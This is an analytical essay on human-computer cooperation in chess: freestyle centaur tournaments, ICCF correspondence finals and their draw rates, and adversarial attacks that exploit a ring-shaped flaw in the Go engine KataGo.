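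During the game, the person decides which lines the engines should search. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a position in which Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won with a queen check. The win depended on a quiet rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later, and several engines scored the position as a draw. Günes trusted the engines' first evaluation, chose another move and drew. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a slight preference for the check, and Stockfish took three minutes to find it. But when the tester entered the check and the three obvious half-moves after it, Stockfish needed only about half a minute to find the sacrifice. Entering moves by hand shortens the search because the engine starts closer to the critical point.

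Engines often recommend different moves, and a centaur can't just pick the move with the higher evaluation, because engines use different scales. In 2013, Stockfish's evaluations were 50 to 60 per cent higher than those of the engine Rybka in the same positions. A better test is to play out each engine's line and use the other engine to look for a refutation. People can also overrule the engines, as ZackS did in the decisive game of the 2005 final, which it won. Nearly every engine the team consulted recommended a quiet pawn move on move 23. The team played a queen move instead, because it forced the opponent to put his own queen on a worse square before he could advance his centre pawns.

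All this uses up time. An engine playing alone makes its prepared opening moves instantly, loses no time to typing or discussion, and keeps analyzing while the opponent thinks. A centaur has to save time on easy moves and spend it on the critical ones. ZackS did this well in that same game. Stephen had tried out the opening in hundreds of games between engines, and after 16 moves the team had two minutes more than at the start, because the clock added 15 seconds per move. They later used the extra time to find out which plans worked. But in an earlier match they spent a lot of time on a possible knight sacrifice without reaching a clear conclusion, and were soon close to losing.

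### The PAL/CSS tournaments

In freestyle chess, players could use any engines, any hardware and any number of helpers. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes per game, plus 15 or 30 seconds per move.

In the first Freestyle tournament, in June 2005, two versions of Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, played alone and failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The larger version beat Michael Adams later that month. With four teams left in the tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

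Four days later, two amateurs playing as ZackS won the tournament. Steven Cramton had a US rating of 1685 and Zackary Stephen one of 1381, and they used three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their opponent in the final was the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a colleague rated over 2600. ZackS won 2½–1½. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly advising them, but he denied it.

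The second and third Freestyle tournaments had very different winners. The team that won the second, in April 2006, relied on Hydra, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). Nickel (2006) reports in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* that Vasik Rajlich, an international master who had written Rybka, led the winning team in the third.

At the sixth event, in 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first out of 112 participants in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but only sixth in the ten-player final. Rajlich won the final with his wife Iweta, also an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Nickel later wrote that the centaurs' superiority was clearer in events where everyone played everyone than in open tournaments, where players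 learned their opponents' names at short notice. This suggests that much of the centaurs' advantage came from preparing for particular opponents.

### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov concluded from ZackS's win that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes the passage.

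The conclusion rests mainly on one tournament. ZackS won the final with one win and three draws, which could easily have gone the other way. Nobody measured the quality of either side's process, so the only evidence that ZackS's was better is that they won. Their opening preparation also gave them chess knowledge that their ratings didn't reflect. Of the next winners, one had exceptional hardware and another had written one of the best engines in the world, which are advantages other than a better process. Still, luck is unlikely to explain everything, because ChessBase noted in 2008 that Cramton had qualified for the final of the eighth event under a new name.

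A larger comparison supports part of Kasparov's claim. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed the same players through ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments and tournaments between engines that the players had selected and tuned. Skill at ordinary chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to success in the other two. Differences in that success came from a separate ability to work with engines rather than from the engines alone, since anyone could get a good one.

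Knowing chess may still help a centaur. Weak players who enter freestyle events are probably unusually good with engines, while a strong player may enter out of curiosity. Chess skill could then seem irrelevant among entrants even if it would help any one of them.

A match from July 2014 shows how a strong player can use an engine badly. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) describes how the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played Stockfish 5 with help from a 2008 version of Rybka, which was about 240 rating points weaker. He lost the first two games. In the first, he played Rybka's top suggestion on move 15 without checking it and lost a pawn for nothing. In the second, he aimed for a locked position and held it for 55 moves. Then, tired, he quickly played a move that Rybka had briefly ranked first, and lost a game he could probably have drawn. Rybka alone would have been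 expected to score only about a fifth of the points, so two losses don't prove that Naroditsky made it worse. But he made both of the mistakes he describes because he didn't check Rybka's suggestions.

### Regan's 850 performances

Tournament victories are few, so Kenneth Regan looked at the quality of the moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS events with 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. A performance is one side's play in one event and includes at least 100 moves. Half of the engine performances came from international computer competitions, and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group of engine testers.

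Regan evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, searching each position to a fixed depth of 19, which rarely took more than 20 seconds. He left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. He ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, by the average error per move, and by the same error scaled to the evaluation of the position. He scaled the error because both people and engines make larger errors when one side is already ahead.

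If freestyle teams of people and engines had been as good as engines alone, they should have taken about half of the top places. Ranked by matching moves, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. But ranked by either measure of error, they took slightly less than half.

The measures can disagree because the matching rate doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. Suppose a centaur matches Stockfish on 70 per cent of its moves and loses 0.2 pawns on each of the others, for an average error of 0.06 pawns. An engine that matches on only 60 per cent of its moves but loses 0.1 pawns on each of the others has a lower average error, 0.04 pawns. Regan doesn't report whether the freestyle teams' non-matching moves lost more on average than the engines' did, but a few human slips would have that effect.

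He traces the engines' low error to the CEGT matches, which did better on these measures than all the other computer events. One likely reason is that the CEGT engines had three minutes a move for the first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had between about 1¾ and 2¾ minutes and spent part of that operating their computers. Engines also tend to play on in dead drawn positions where people would agree to a draw, which lowers their average error.

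The choice of judge also matters. Regan's original 2010 study used Rybka 3, but many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves might have matched the judge's for that reason alone. He repeated the work with Stockfish 4 because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed when those teams played.

This removes the most obvious bias, but probably not all of it. A team that prefers moves on which several engines agree will tend to match another engine more often, even when those moves are no better than the alternatives. Conversely, when a team correctly overrules its engines, a quick search by Stockfish 4 may count its best moves as errors. The 85 places are therefore strong evidence that centaurs chose differently from engines playing alone, but weaker evidence that they chose better. They also describe only the best performances.

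### How long the advantage lasted

The most useful later test is the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 players each played every other player once, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. They could play as centaurs or let an engine play by itself, and centaurs had played engines 96 times by the end of round 18. Nickel, who directed the tournament, gives the results.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaurs' score |
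|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 27–21 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 15–15 |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 9–4 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2½–2½ |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 53½–42½ |

A score of 53½ out of 96 corresponds to an advantage of 40 rating points. But the centaurs had White more often, and they scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. If they had played White and Black equally often, their advantage would have been about 30 points, with a margin of error of more than 40. So by 2014 the centaurs were probably still slightly better, but the result could be chance. They gained no advantage against Cryptic, a private engine on very powerful hardware.

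Centaurs took the top places. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) lists Anson Williams's team first with 20½ points out of 29, a point ahead of Alcala, who played alone. But people lost points in ways an engine wouldn't. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) identifies five games in which a mouse slip, a wrong input or a similar accident clearly changed the result.

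By 2017 the advantage had become too small to detect. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Molina, posting as Ozymandias, calculated performance ratings for this tournament, which was held on the same server. After 20 rounds, the two highest-rated regular players were engines, at 2600 and 2594, followed by three centaurs between 2587 and 2589. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since each rating has a standard error of about 25 points.

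The same list allows a fairer comparison, because some participants switched between the two ways of playing. Nine played at least four games in each. Four had higher ratings as centaurs and five as engines, and the average difference was practically zero. A sample of nine people with about 20 games each is too small to rule out a small benefit from playing as a centaur, but a large one would probably have been visible.

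In Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, Molina agrees that centaurs still play better than engines, but calls the gap between the best of each negligible and says that playing as a centaur had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Thomas Zipproth, who competed with an engine and an opening book of his own, adds that most wins came from errors in the opponents' opening books or from games against the few weak players.

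Judging by results, the human advantage in games played at one sitting therefore disappeared sometime between 2014 and 2017. Draws make it hard to be more precise. About nine games in ten were drawn in 2017, and at that rate a side that won every decisive game would score only 55 per cent, which corresponds to 35 rating points. People might still have understood some positions better than their engines without winning more games. The advantage may have lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players had days for each move and so more time to add something of their own.

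Since then, programs have taken over even the choice between engines. In the Marginal Revolution post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, the economist Tyler Cowen points to work by DeepMind's Tom Zahavy and colleagues, who combined up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero, each with a different style. When one version got stuck, the system switched to another, and the group played better than AlphaZero alone.

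### A simulated centaur

Even if people no longer help, their judgement might still contain something useful that nobody knows how to extract. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) looked for it in *Modeling the Centaur* by simulating a team. Maia, a neural network trained to imitate people's moves, took the human's place and played like someone rated about 1900. Its partner was Leela, which had learned only from games against itself. Neither searched ahead. When they chose different moves, a selector picked one of the two.

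Shoresh and Loewenstein tried several selectors. One was a strong version of Stockfish, which evaluated both moves and picked the one it rated higher. Another was a network trained on the outcomes of earlier games. Its input was only the position, not the two moves, so it had to learn which partner to rely on in which positions. The last was an "oracle", which simulated the rest of the game after each move, using the opponent's actual program, and picked the move that led to the better result.

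Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, playing both colours from each of 500 opening positions. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Player or selector | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, Stockfish selecting with its shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Team, Stockfish selecting, best result | 0.50 |
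| Team, trained selector | 0.54 |
| Team, oracle | 0.80 |

The trained selector scored 0.19 higher than Leela alone and 0.14 higher than Maia alone. The comparison with Maia is fairer because Maia was the better partner here, and that gain is worth about 100 rating points against this opponent. The trained selector also did better than Stockfish did as selector, even though Stockfish searching at full depth would have scored 0.94 if it had been free to choose its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because Stockfish evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could pick a strong move that neither Maia nor Leela could follow up.

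The researchers then replaced Leela with successively stronger networks and strengthened the opponent to match. Both Stockfish and the trained selector still improved on Leela alone with the first of these networks, but neither did with the two strongest. The oracle continued to find large gains while using Maia's moves only rarely. A few of Maia's moves were therefore very valuable, but only the oracle could identify them.

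The oracle's gains don't show that Maia understood anything Leela had missed. Suppose two moves are equally good and each would win half the time, depending on mistakes nobody could foresee. A selector that sees how both games end can pick a winner three times out of four. It gets this benefit from seeing the future, which no human player can do, and it gets another chance every time the partners disagree.

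The trained selector is more realistic, since it uses no information about the future. But it learned from a huge number of games by the same two partners against the same opponent, and Shoresh and Loewenstein didn't test whether its skill would carry over to others. They also couldn't turn its choices into advice a person could use. In the early 1980s, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko had found that people were better at positional problems and machines at tactical ones. In the new experiment, no single feature of the position, such as the material or the pawn structure, strongly predicted which partner the selector would choose. A selector trained on a simple weighted sum of such features picked the same partner every time.

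The experiment used Maia in place of people. Maia reproduces the moves that players of a certain strength tend to choose, but it can't calculate, explain a plan, or revise its choice after receiving the engine's suggestion. A human partner does all of these things, and also gets tired and makes mouse slips. The experiment could therefore underestimate or overestimate people. It also didn't test the gap between people and today's engines, since even its strongest Leela played without searching.

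### Human-AI teams outside chess

The fading gains fit a broader pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on tasks such as spotting fake reviews and diagnosing disease. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

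Freestyle chess between 2005 and 2008 looks like an exception, because engines were already stronger than nearly all of the people who improved on them. Those people had chosen their own engines, knew the engines' weaknesses and had practised with them for years, whereas participants in a typical experiment see one system's recommendation and decide whether to accept it. Tournaments also draw attention to the best teams, while the pooled experiments measure average ones, so many freestyle players may have done worse than their engines would have alone without anyone writing about it.

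## Correspondence chess when both sides use engines

Freestyle players had only minutes to improve on their engines' choices, and by 2017 they did no better than engines playing alone. Correspondence players have days, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them all use engines, so its championships ought to show whether a person with plenty of time can still improve on an engine. But for the past few years, nearly every top-level game has ended in a draw.

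### The rules and the equipment

The ICCF rules that took effect in January 2026 require players to "decide their own moves" (ICCF, 2026). Players may first consult any publicly available source, including engines, books, databases of old games and endgame tablebases. They may not discuss a position with another person, except a teammate in a team event. Each entrant in an individual championship is therefore a single person who may use engines.

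Players get 50 days for every ten moves, or five days a move on average. Time saved carries over, and a reply within 24 hours uses no time. After 20 days on a single move, each further day counts double. Players can also stop their clocks for 45 days of leave a year, but their computers can keep running during that time. Once only seven pieces remain, a player can claim the result given by the tablebase.

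Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, describes what competing at the top requires. He has two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, about 200 times the speed Pohl measured on one thread of a notebook computer. He needs both because he plays 16 games at once in a final and one machine might fail. He recommends retiring before competing at this level, and having a home generator because his analysis runs often last for days.

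Before the first move, players have a month to go through their opponents' old games and look for weak openings. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, they can also look up almost any opening move in a Chinese database of engine evaluations, or in two ChessBase collections that record its users' moves and computer analysis. Later in the game, they can search for earlier games with a similar pawn structure.

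### How the wins disappeared

Berliner finished the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of anyone else. Recent finals look very different. The table draws on ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* and Edwards's results table for the 32nd. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the result of the 33rd, and the next year's report (Tani, 2026) describes the 34th as it stood on 23 August 2026.

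| Final | Began | Games finished | Draws | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29th | June 2015 | 136 | 123 | 13 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 119 | 17, of which 13 against one player |
| 33rd | November 2022 | 136 | 126 | 10, all because an opponent died |
| 34th | December 2024 | about 57 of 105 | about 57 | 0 |

In the 29th final, eight different players won at least one game. Aleksandr Dronov took the title with three wins and no losses.

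Of the 17 wins in the 32nd final, 13 were against Steffen Bock, who drew his other three games. He had the fourth-highest rating in the field, so he probably stopped playing. The other 16 players won only four of their 120 games against each other. Edwards beat Bock and Miroslav Michalek, but one of those wins came from a clerical error, so he may have become world champion without outplaying anyone.

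Three other players matched Edwards's nine points and two wins. The tie-break adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the final scores of those the player drew with. Edwards won it by 68.25 to 68 because he had beaten Michalek, who finished half a point above the players the other three had beaten.

In the 33rd final, nobody won a game by playing better chess. Dronov died with ten games unfinished, and his opponents in those games received the points. They had drawn everything else, so all ten became joint champions. The remaining six players had already drawn with Dronov, and drew all their other games too. They missed the title by half a point because their games with him had ended too soon. (Under the 2026 rules, such games usually go to adjudicators, who decide what the result should have been.)

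Three of the ten champions were Russian, and none of them lost a game in the final, which began when sanctions were already in force. This counts against Edwards's claim that nobody can compete without powerful computers, for which he cites Russian players who could not buy them because of sanctions and finished near the bottom of the team championship. Powerful hardware may help a player to win, but much less powerful hardware seems to be enough for a draw.

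Draws are less common further down the rating list. In the forum discussion *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021), Molina, again posting as Ozymandias, gives figures for the previous three years. Close to 60 per cent of games were drawn, excluding the weakest players, who probably didn't use a computer at all. Also excluding those who only checked some positions with an engine raised the figure to over 75 per cent. It was 90 per cent among roughly the best 2,500 players and over 95 per cent among the best thousand. How people use their engines therefore affects results, but mostly because some hardly use them, and the differences in results almost vanish among players who all use them thoroughly.

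The rise in draws began before neural networks greatly improved engines from about 2020, although Edwards blames the networks for it. ICCF's *2010 Congress* (2010) records that the federation's president, Eric Ruch, presented statistics suggesting that draws were becoming more common, and that the delegates set up a working group on the problem. By the 29th final, which began five years later, nine games in ten were draws. Neural networks may since have removed most of the remaining wins.

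Some leading players have lost interest. The organizers could find only 15 qualified players for the 34th final instead of the usual 17, and have put off the 35th until 2027, hoping to fill it. But correspondence chess is not dying out at the lower levels, where people still win games. Entries for the preliminary round rose by 23 per cent in 2026.

### Edwards's new moves and long plans

Edwards denies that he became champion because he had the best computers. He says the ideas in his best games were his own and that he used engines to test them.

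One of his examples is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards put a bishop on d3, which appears to lose a knight. Engines did not recommend the move, even after days of analysis. But once Black has trapped the knight, White can sacrifice the bishop on h7 and win by force. Engine analysis confirmed this when Edwards entered the moves leading up to the sacrifice. He was well placed to spot the idea because he had written a book about that sacrifice.

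The sacrifice comes only eight half-moves after the bishop move, well within an engine's search depth. Edwards suspects that the engines stopped searching the line early because it seemed to lose a piece. If so, he contributed by making them search it again.

His main example since neural networks arrived is the Osipov game, from the 32nd final. Edwards, playing White, had chosen an opening that would lock most of the pawns in place. He planned to threaten to open lines on the queenside, so that Black would push a pawn to a4 to prevent it. Then he would induce Black to advance the b-pawn to b5, b4 and b3. With the queenside closed, he could shelter his king there, move both rooks to the g-file, and push the pawns in front of them to break through on the kingside. He was sure that Black would have no defence.

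The first step was complete by move 29, but the second took until move 71. Edwards ran his engines for five days or more on every move of this phase. They evaluated a dozen or more moves as equally good and never found the plan, but they helped him find the best square for each piece as the position changed. The 50-move rule blocked the third step, so he exchanged a pair of pawns on move 79 and soon had a protected passed pawn in the centre, which no enemy pawn could stop. He still thought he was better, but the game ended in a draw on move 119.

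Edwards takes the equal evaluations as evidence that the engines couldn't find the plan. But the evaluations may have been correct. If the position was a draw and a dozen moves all kept it that way, a perfect player would rate them equally too. The result doesn't settle which explanation is right, because White never completed the plan.

Even so, when an engine rates a dozen moves as equal, a person can pick the one that is hardest to defend against. This helps only if the opponent might fail to defend. A simple test would be to have an engine play Black from move 30 while Edwards tries the plan again.

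The wins Edwards uses as evidence are also fairly old. Those with dates come from events that began in 2014, 2016 and 2017. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he is more pessimistic than in his magazine article, and writes that long manoeuvring with locked pawns may be the main hope left for people. He also says he contributed much less to three of his games as Black in the final. The openings led to forcing lines, and he let the computer find the draw.

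### Ham's view that almost nothing is left

In January 2021, Stephen Ham wrote in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* that human input in top ICCF games was "now 99% eliminated", apart from the players' taste in openings. Ham had played the engines Fritz and Nimzo by correspondence two decades earlier. By his own account, he was the highest-rated ICCF grandmaster in America when he wrote the article and had played 240 games.

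In his experience, engine evaluations sometimes reversed even after long searches. But several moves usually hold the draw, so an engine can misjudge many positions without losing the game.

Ham and Edwards disagree less than the 99 per cent figure suggests, and that figure is not a measurement. Both leave the choice of opening to the person, and Edwards's best ideas came largely from that stage. He had prepared the bishop move against Lobanov before the game started, and he chose the opening against Osipov for its pawn structure. He and Ham disagree about whether a person adds anything after choosing the opening.

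Neither Edwards nor Ham can tell directly whether people add anything to the engines. Edwards can remember times when he overruled an engine and turned out to be right, but he can't see how those games would have gone if he had played the engine's move. Ham can see that nearly every game ends in a draw, but that would happen whether people added nothing or all added about the same amount.

### What the draws hide

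The 33rd and 34th finals have produced about 183 games that ended normally, all of them draws. If each game has a chance d of producing a winner, then

chance of 183 draws in a row = (1 − d)^183.

This probability falls to 5 per cent when d is about 1.6 per cent, so that is the upper limit on the rate of decisive games at 95 per cent confidence. Even if the rate were that high and the better side won every decisive game, that side would score only 50.8 per cent, an advantage of about six Elo points.

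The upper limit is a little too low. About 48 games in the 34th final were still running in August 2026, and they may be more likely to produce a winner than the games that finished early, since players can agree to a draw quickly but usually need a long time to win. In the 32nd final, however, the last 38 results were all draws. If two of the 48 games produced a winner, the limit would rise to about 2.7 per cent, or nine to ten Elo points. The calculation also treats the games as independent, although the same few players appear in many of them and often choose the same openings.

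Players can differ greatly in skill even when they are only a few Elo points apart. Suppose a person with an engine makes a losing mistake in one game out of a thousand, while an engine alone makes one in a hundred. The person with the engine is ten times as reliable but would score only 50.45 per cent against the engine alone, a lead of three Elo points. That lead would exceed two standard errors only after about 540 games, or four complete finals.

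More importantly, the finals don't compare people using engines with engines playing alone, because officially every game had a person on both sides. If each finalist made the engine 100 rating points stronger, the results would look much the same as if none of them had helped. Some finalists may play the engine's first choice every time. Under the rules, players must decide their own moves, but nobody can check how they do it.

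### A machine with five days a move

Edwards calls it a fantasy that people could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and he invites those who believe it to prove it. But Uri Blass, who took part in the same discussion as Ham, doubted that a player with a neural network engine could win even one game in ten against Stockfish 10, an older version without a network, if Stockfish had eight hours a move. Nobody seems to have published a controlled match that would show who is right.

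Even a clear win for Edwards wouldn't prove that correspondence chess still needs people, because an engine on its default settings plays worse than a machine alone could with five days a move. Developers test their engines mainly in fast games and adjust the rules for dropping unpromising lines to suit those games. A shortcut that saves time in a one-minute game could make the engine overlook a move like Edwards's bishop to d3 for days.

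A program written for correspondence chess could avoid much of this. It could search each plausible move separately, step forward along each line and start a new search from there, and compare the results of several engines. Edwards recommends much the same routine to human players, including going back to moves the engine has already rejected. A program could follow it without understanding why the sacrifice on h7 works. In a locked position, it could play thousands of fast games against itself to find which arrangement of pieces wins most often.

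So how much a person contributes depends on what they are compared with. Someone like Edwards might add a lot to an engine with default settings but nothing to a well-designed program that automates the analysis. There has been little reason to build such a program for ICCF events, since the federation admits only human players and bans anyone from running extra accounts, by hand or automatically.

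### A test that could settle it

A proper experiment would compare a correspondence grandmaster using engines, an engine on its default settings, and a program designed to use days of computing well. All three would have the same hardware and time per move. They would play under code names so that nobody could prepare for a particular opponent or guess which players were human.

The games would also have to produce winners. The engine championships achieve this by starting from openings that give one side a large advantage, often nearly a winning one. Each pair of players plays every opening twice, switching colours. Larry Kaufman suggests the same for correspondence chess. If half the games had a winner, 100 games between two kinds of player would be enough to detect an advantage of about 50 Elo points, and probably a smaller one, because playing both sides of each opening cancels some of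 the luck.

Ham thinks that compulsory bad openings "will NEVER be popular" with correspondence players, who would have to suffer the consequences for a year or more. An experimenter would probably have to pay them. Chess960 would be more attractive, because it doesn't deliberately favour one side, but Kaufman says that it is also hopelessly drawn with strong engines and long time limits.

The experiment would also have to exclude games lost for reasons other than chess. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that several players forfeited games on time in that event, which significantly disturbed the results. Because the expected difference is only a few points, a handful of forfeits could decide the result.

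A serious drawback of starting from fixed openings is that it removes the choice of opening, the one contribution that both Ham and Edwards credit to people. Part of the experiment would therefore have to let the players choose, even though most of those games would be drawn. The researchers could then count how often each side reached a promising position after 20 moves. They would need an engine to judge that, but it might undervalue the kind of locked position that Edwards aims for.

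### Getting more out of a draw

Another approach is to score draws differently. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a tournament to test a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia. It began on the ICCF server on 15 November 2025 and has 13 players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, who play 78 games in all. Rutar donated the $2,000 prize money.

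In Rutar's system, a win counts 5–0. If the game is drawn but one side has more material at the end, that side gets three points and the other gets one. Draws with equal material count 2–2, as do draws before move 31, according to a reader's explanation below the article. A player who ends up with a rook against a knight, normally a draw, would therefore get three points. Rutar expects this to discourage White from choosing lifeless openings, because White's first-move advantage should more often lead to extra material.

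The same reader objects that extra material isn't always an advantage, and that players would stop sacrificing pawns for an attack. Scoring material would change what the players are trying to do. It could also favour people at first, because developers have built engines to win or draw, not to finish a drawn game with an extra pawn. Human success might then only show that people had adapted to the new rules sooner, as in the early odds games.

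The ICCF also lets organizers break ties by how well players predict each other. During an agreed part of the game, each player sends a guess at the opponent's next move along with every move, and gets a point for each correct guess. If the game is drawn, the better guesser wins the tie-break. The guesses could be useful evidence about human input, though they have little to do with who played better. If players mostly copied similar engines, they should predict each other very often, except in positions like Osipov's, where a dozen moves look equally good.

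Nobody appeared to have published results from the Rutar trial by early December 2026. The tournament may well still be running, because at the ICCF's standard pace two players who use all their time need 400 days to reach move 40. Its results could show whether the new scoring separates strong correspondence players better than counting wins does, but not how much those players add to their engines, because the tournament includes no engine playing alone.

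## Finding an engine's weaknesses instead of outplaying it

Correspondence players almost never beat each other now, because engines rarely make a losing mistake in the positions that good play leads to. But good play reaches only a tiny share of all possible positions. A player who knows a type of position that an engine misjudges can steer every game towards it, even with moves that would lose against any other opponent.

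A rating shows how well an engine does on average against the opponents it meets. Exploitability is how much it loses to the opponent that suits it worst:

exploitability = best score any strategy can get against the engine − score with perfect play on both sides.

A strong engine can be highly exploitable with almost no effect on its rating. Suppose an engine loses whenever a certain pattern appears, which happens in one game in a thousand. The flaw lowers its rating by less than one point, but an opponent who can produce the pattern at will wins every game.

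Extra time and people should help more with finding flaws than with ordinary play. A team has to keep finding good moves throughout an ordinary game, but it only has to find a flaw once, because its members can then repeat the trick and teach it to others, as long as nobody changes the engine. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of revealing a flaw, 5,000 attempts will reveal it more than 99 per cent of the time. More people and attempts don't help if nobody would ever try the right thing, which is also true of finding a good move.

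### The encircled group

The best-known example comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the attacking program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could get the network's output for any position but had no access to the network's weights.

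The attacking program first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired engine, and it found a much more serious flaw.

In one typical game, the attacker opened so badly that KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90 per cent before move 10. On move 20 the attacker began a small group that looked hopeless. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined up into a ring. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the whole ring. In games like this,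 KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offers an explanation in the discussion *Go has been un-solved*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points. The network can count a group's liberties point by point, passing the running total along the stones. This works for a line or a branching shape. In a ring, though, the total can go round and include the same liberties more than once, so a group in great danger looks safe. Wu found that the error disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. He thinks such large rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, too rarely for the network to learn a better method.

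Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already superhuman at 128 visits. With 4,096 visits, it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to the attacker. Its loss rate fell slowly with more search, to 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million. Ten million visits would take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer. In five positions where KataGo had made a mistake, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

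The attacker itself is a very weak Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on the Go server KGS and earned a novice's rank. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it.

### Learning the attack by hand

A machine found the flaw, through training that took the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor, or 14 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Most of those people were probably practising or analysing games rather than looking for the engine's weaknesses.

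Go players already knew of other weaknesses. Engines played some complicated openings badly and often misjudged ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Wu had fixed both problems in KataGo by hand. Copying an engine's moves in mirror image also won occasional games. None of these tricks reliably beat a top engine that was searching properly.

People could learn the ring attack once the attacking program had found it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the program's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on KGS at the time. By the Elo formula, that score would put Pelrine about 460 points above the bot, so ratings are a poor guide to results when one player knows a flaw in the other.

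Pelrine also won when the bot started with three, five and nine extra stones. With nine, a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other top engines.

Pelrine could also adapt the method better than the program that discovered it. The program won only 6.1 per cent of its games against another engine, Leela Zero, partly because it predicted Leela Zero's moves with KataGo's network. Pelrine, who understood the general idea, beat Leela Zero by hand, even though the engine used 100,000 visits a move.

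### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games to start from positions with rings. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players, who by then knew to look for rings, found more kinds that caused the engine to make mistakes.

The repair worked against the original attacker, which won none of 400 games against a May 2023 version that searched ahead. But after more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

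In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of Wu's repair and two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new engine around a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't depend on passing information between neighbouring points. They then trained new attackers against each engine.

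| Repair | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

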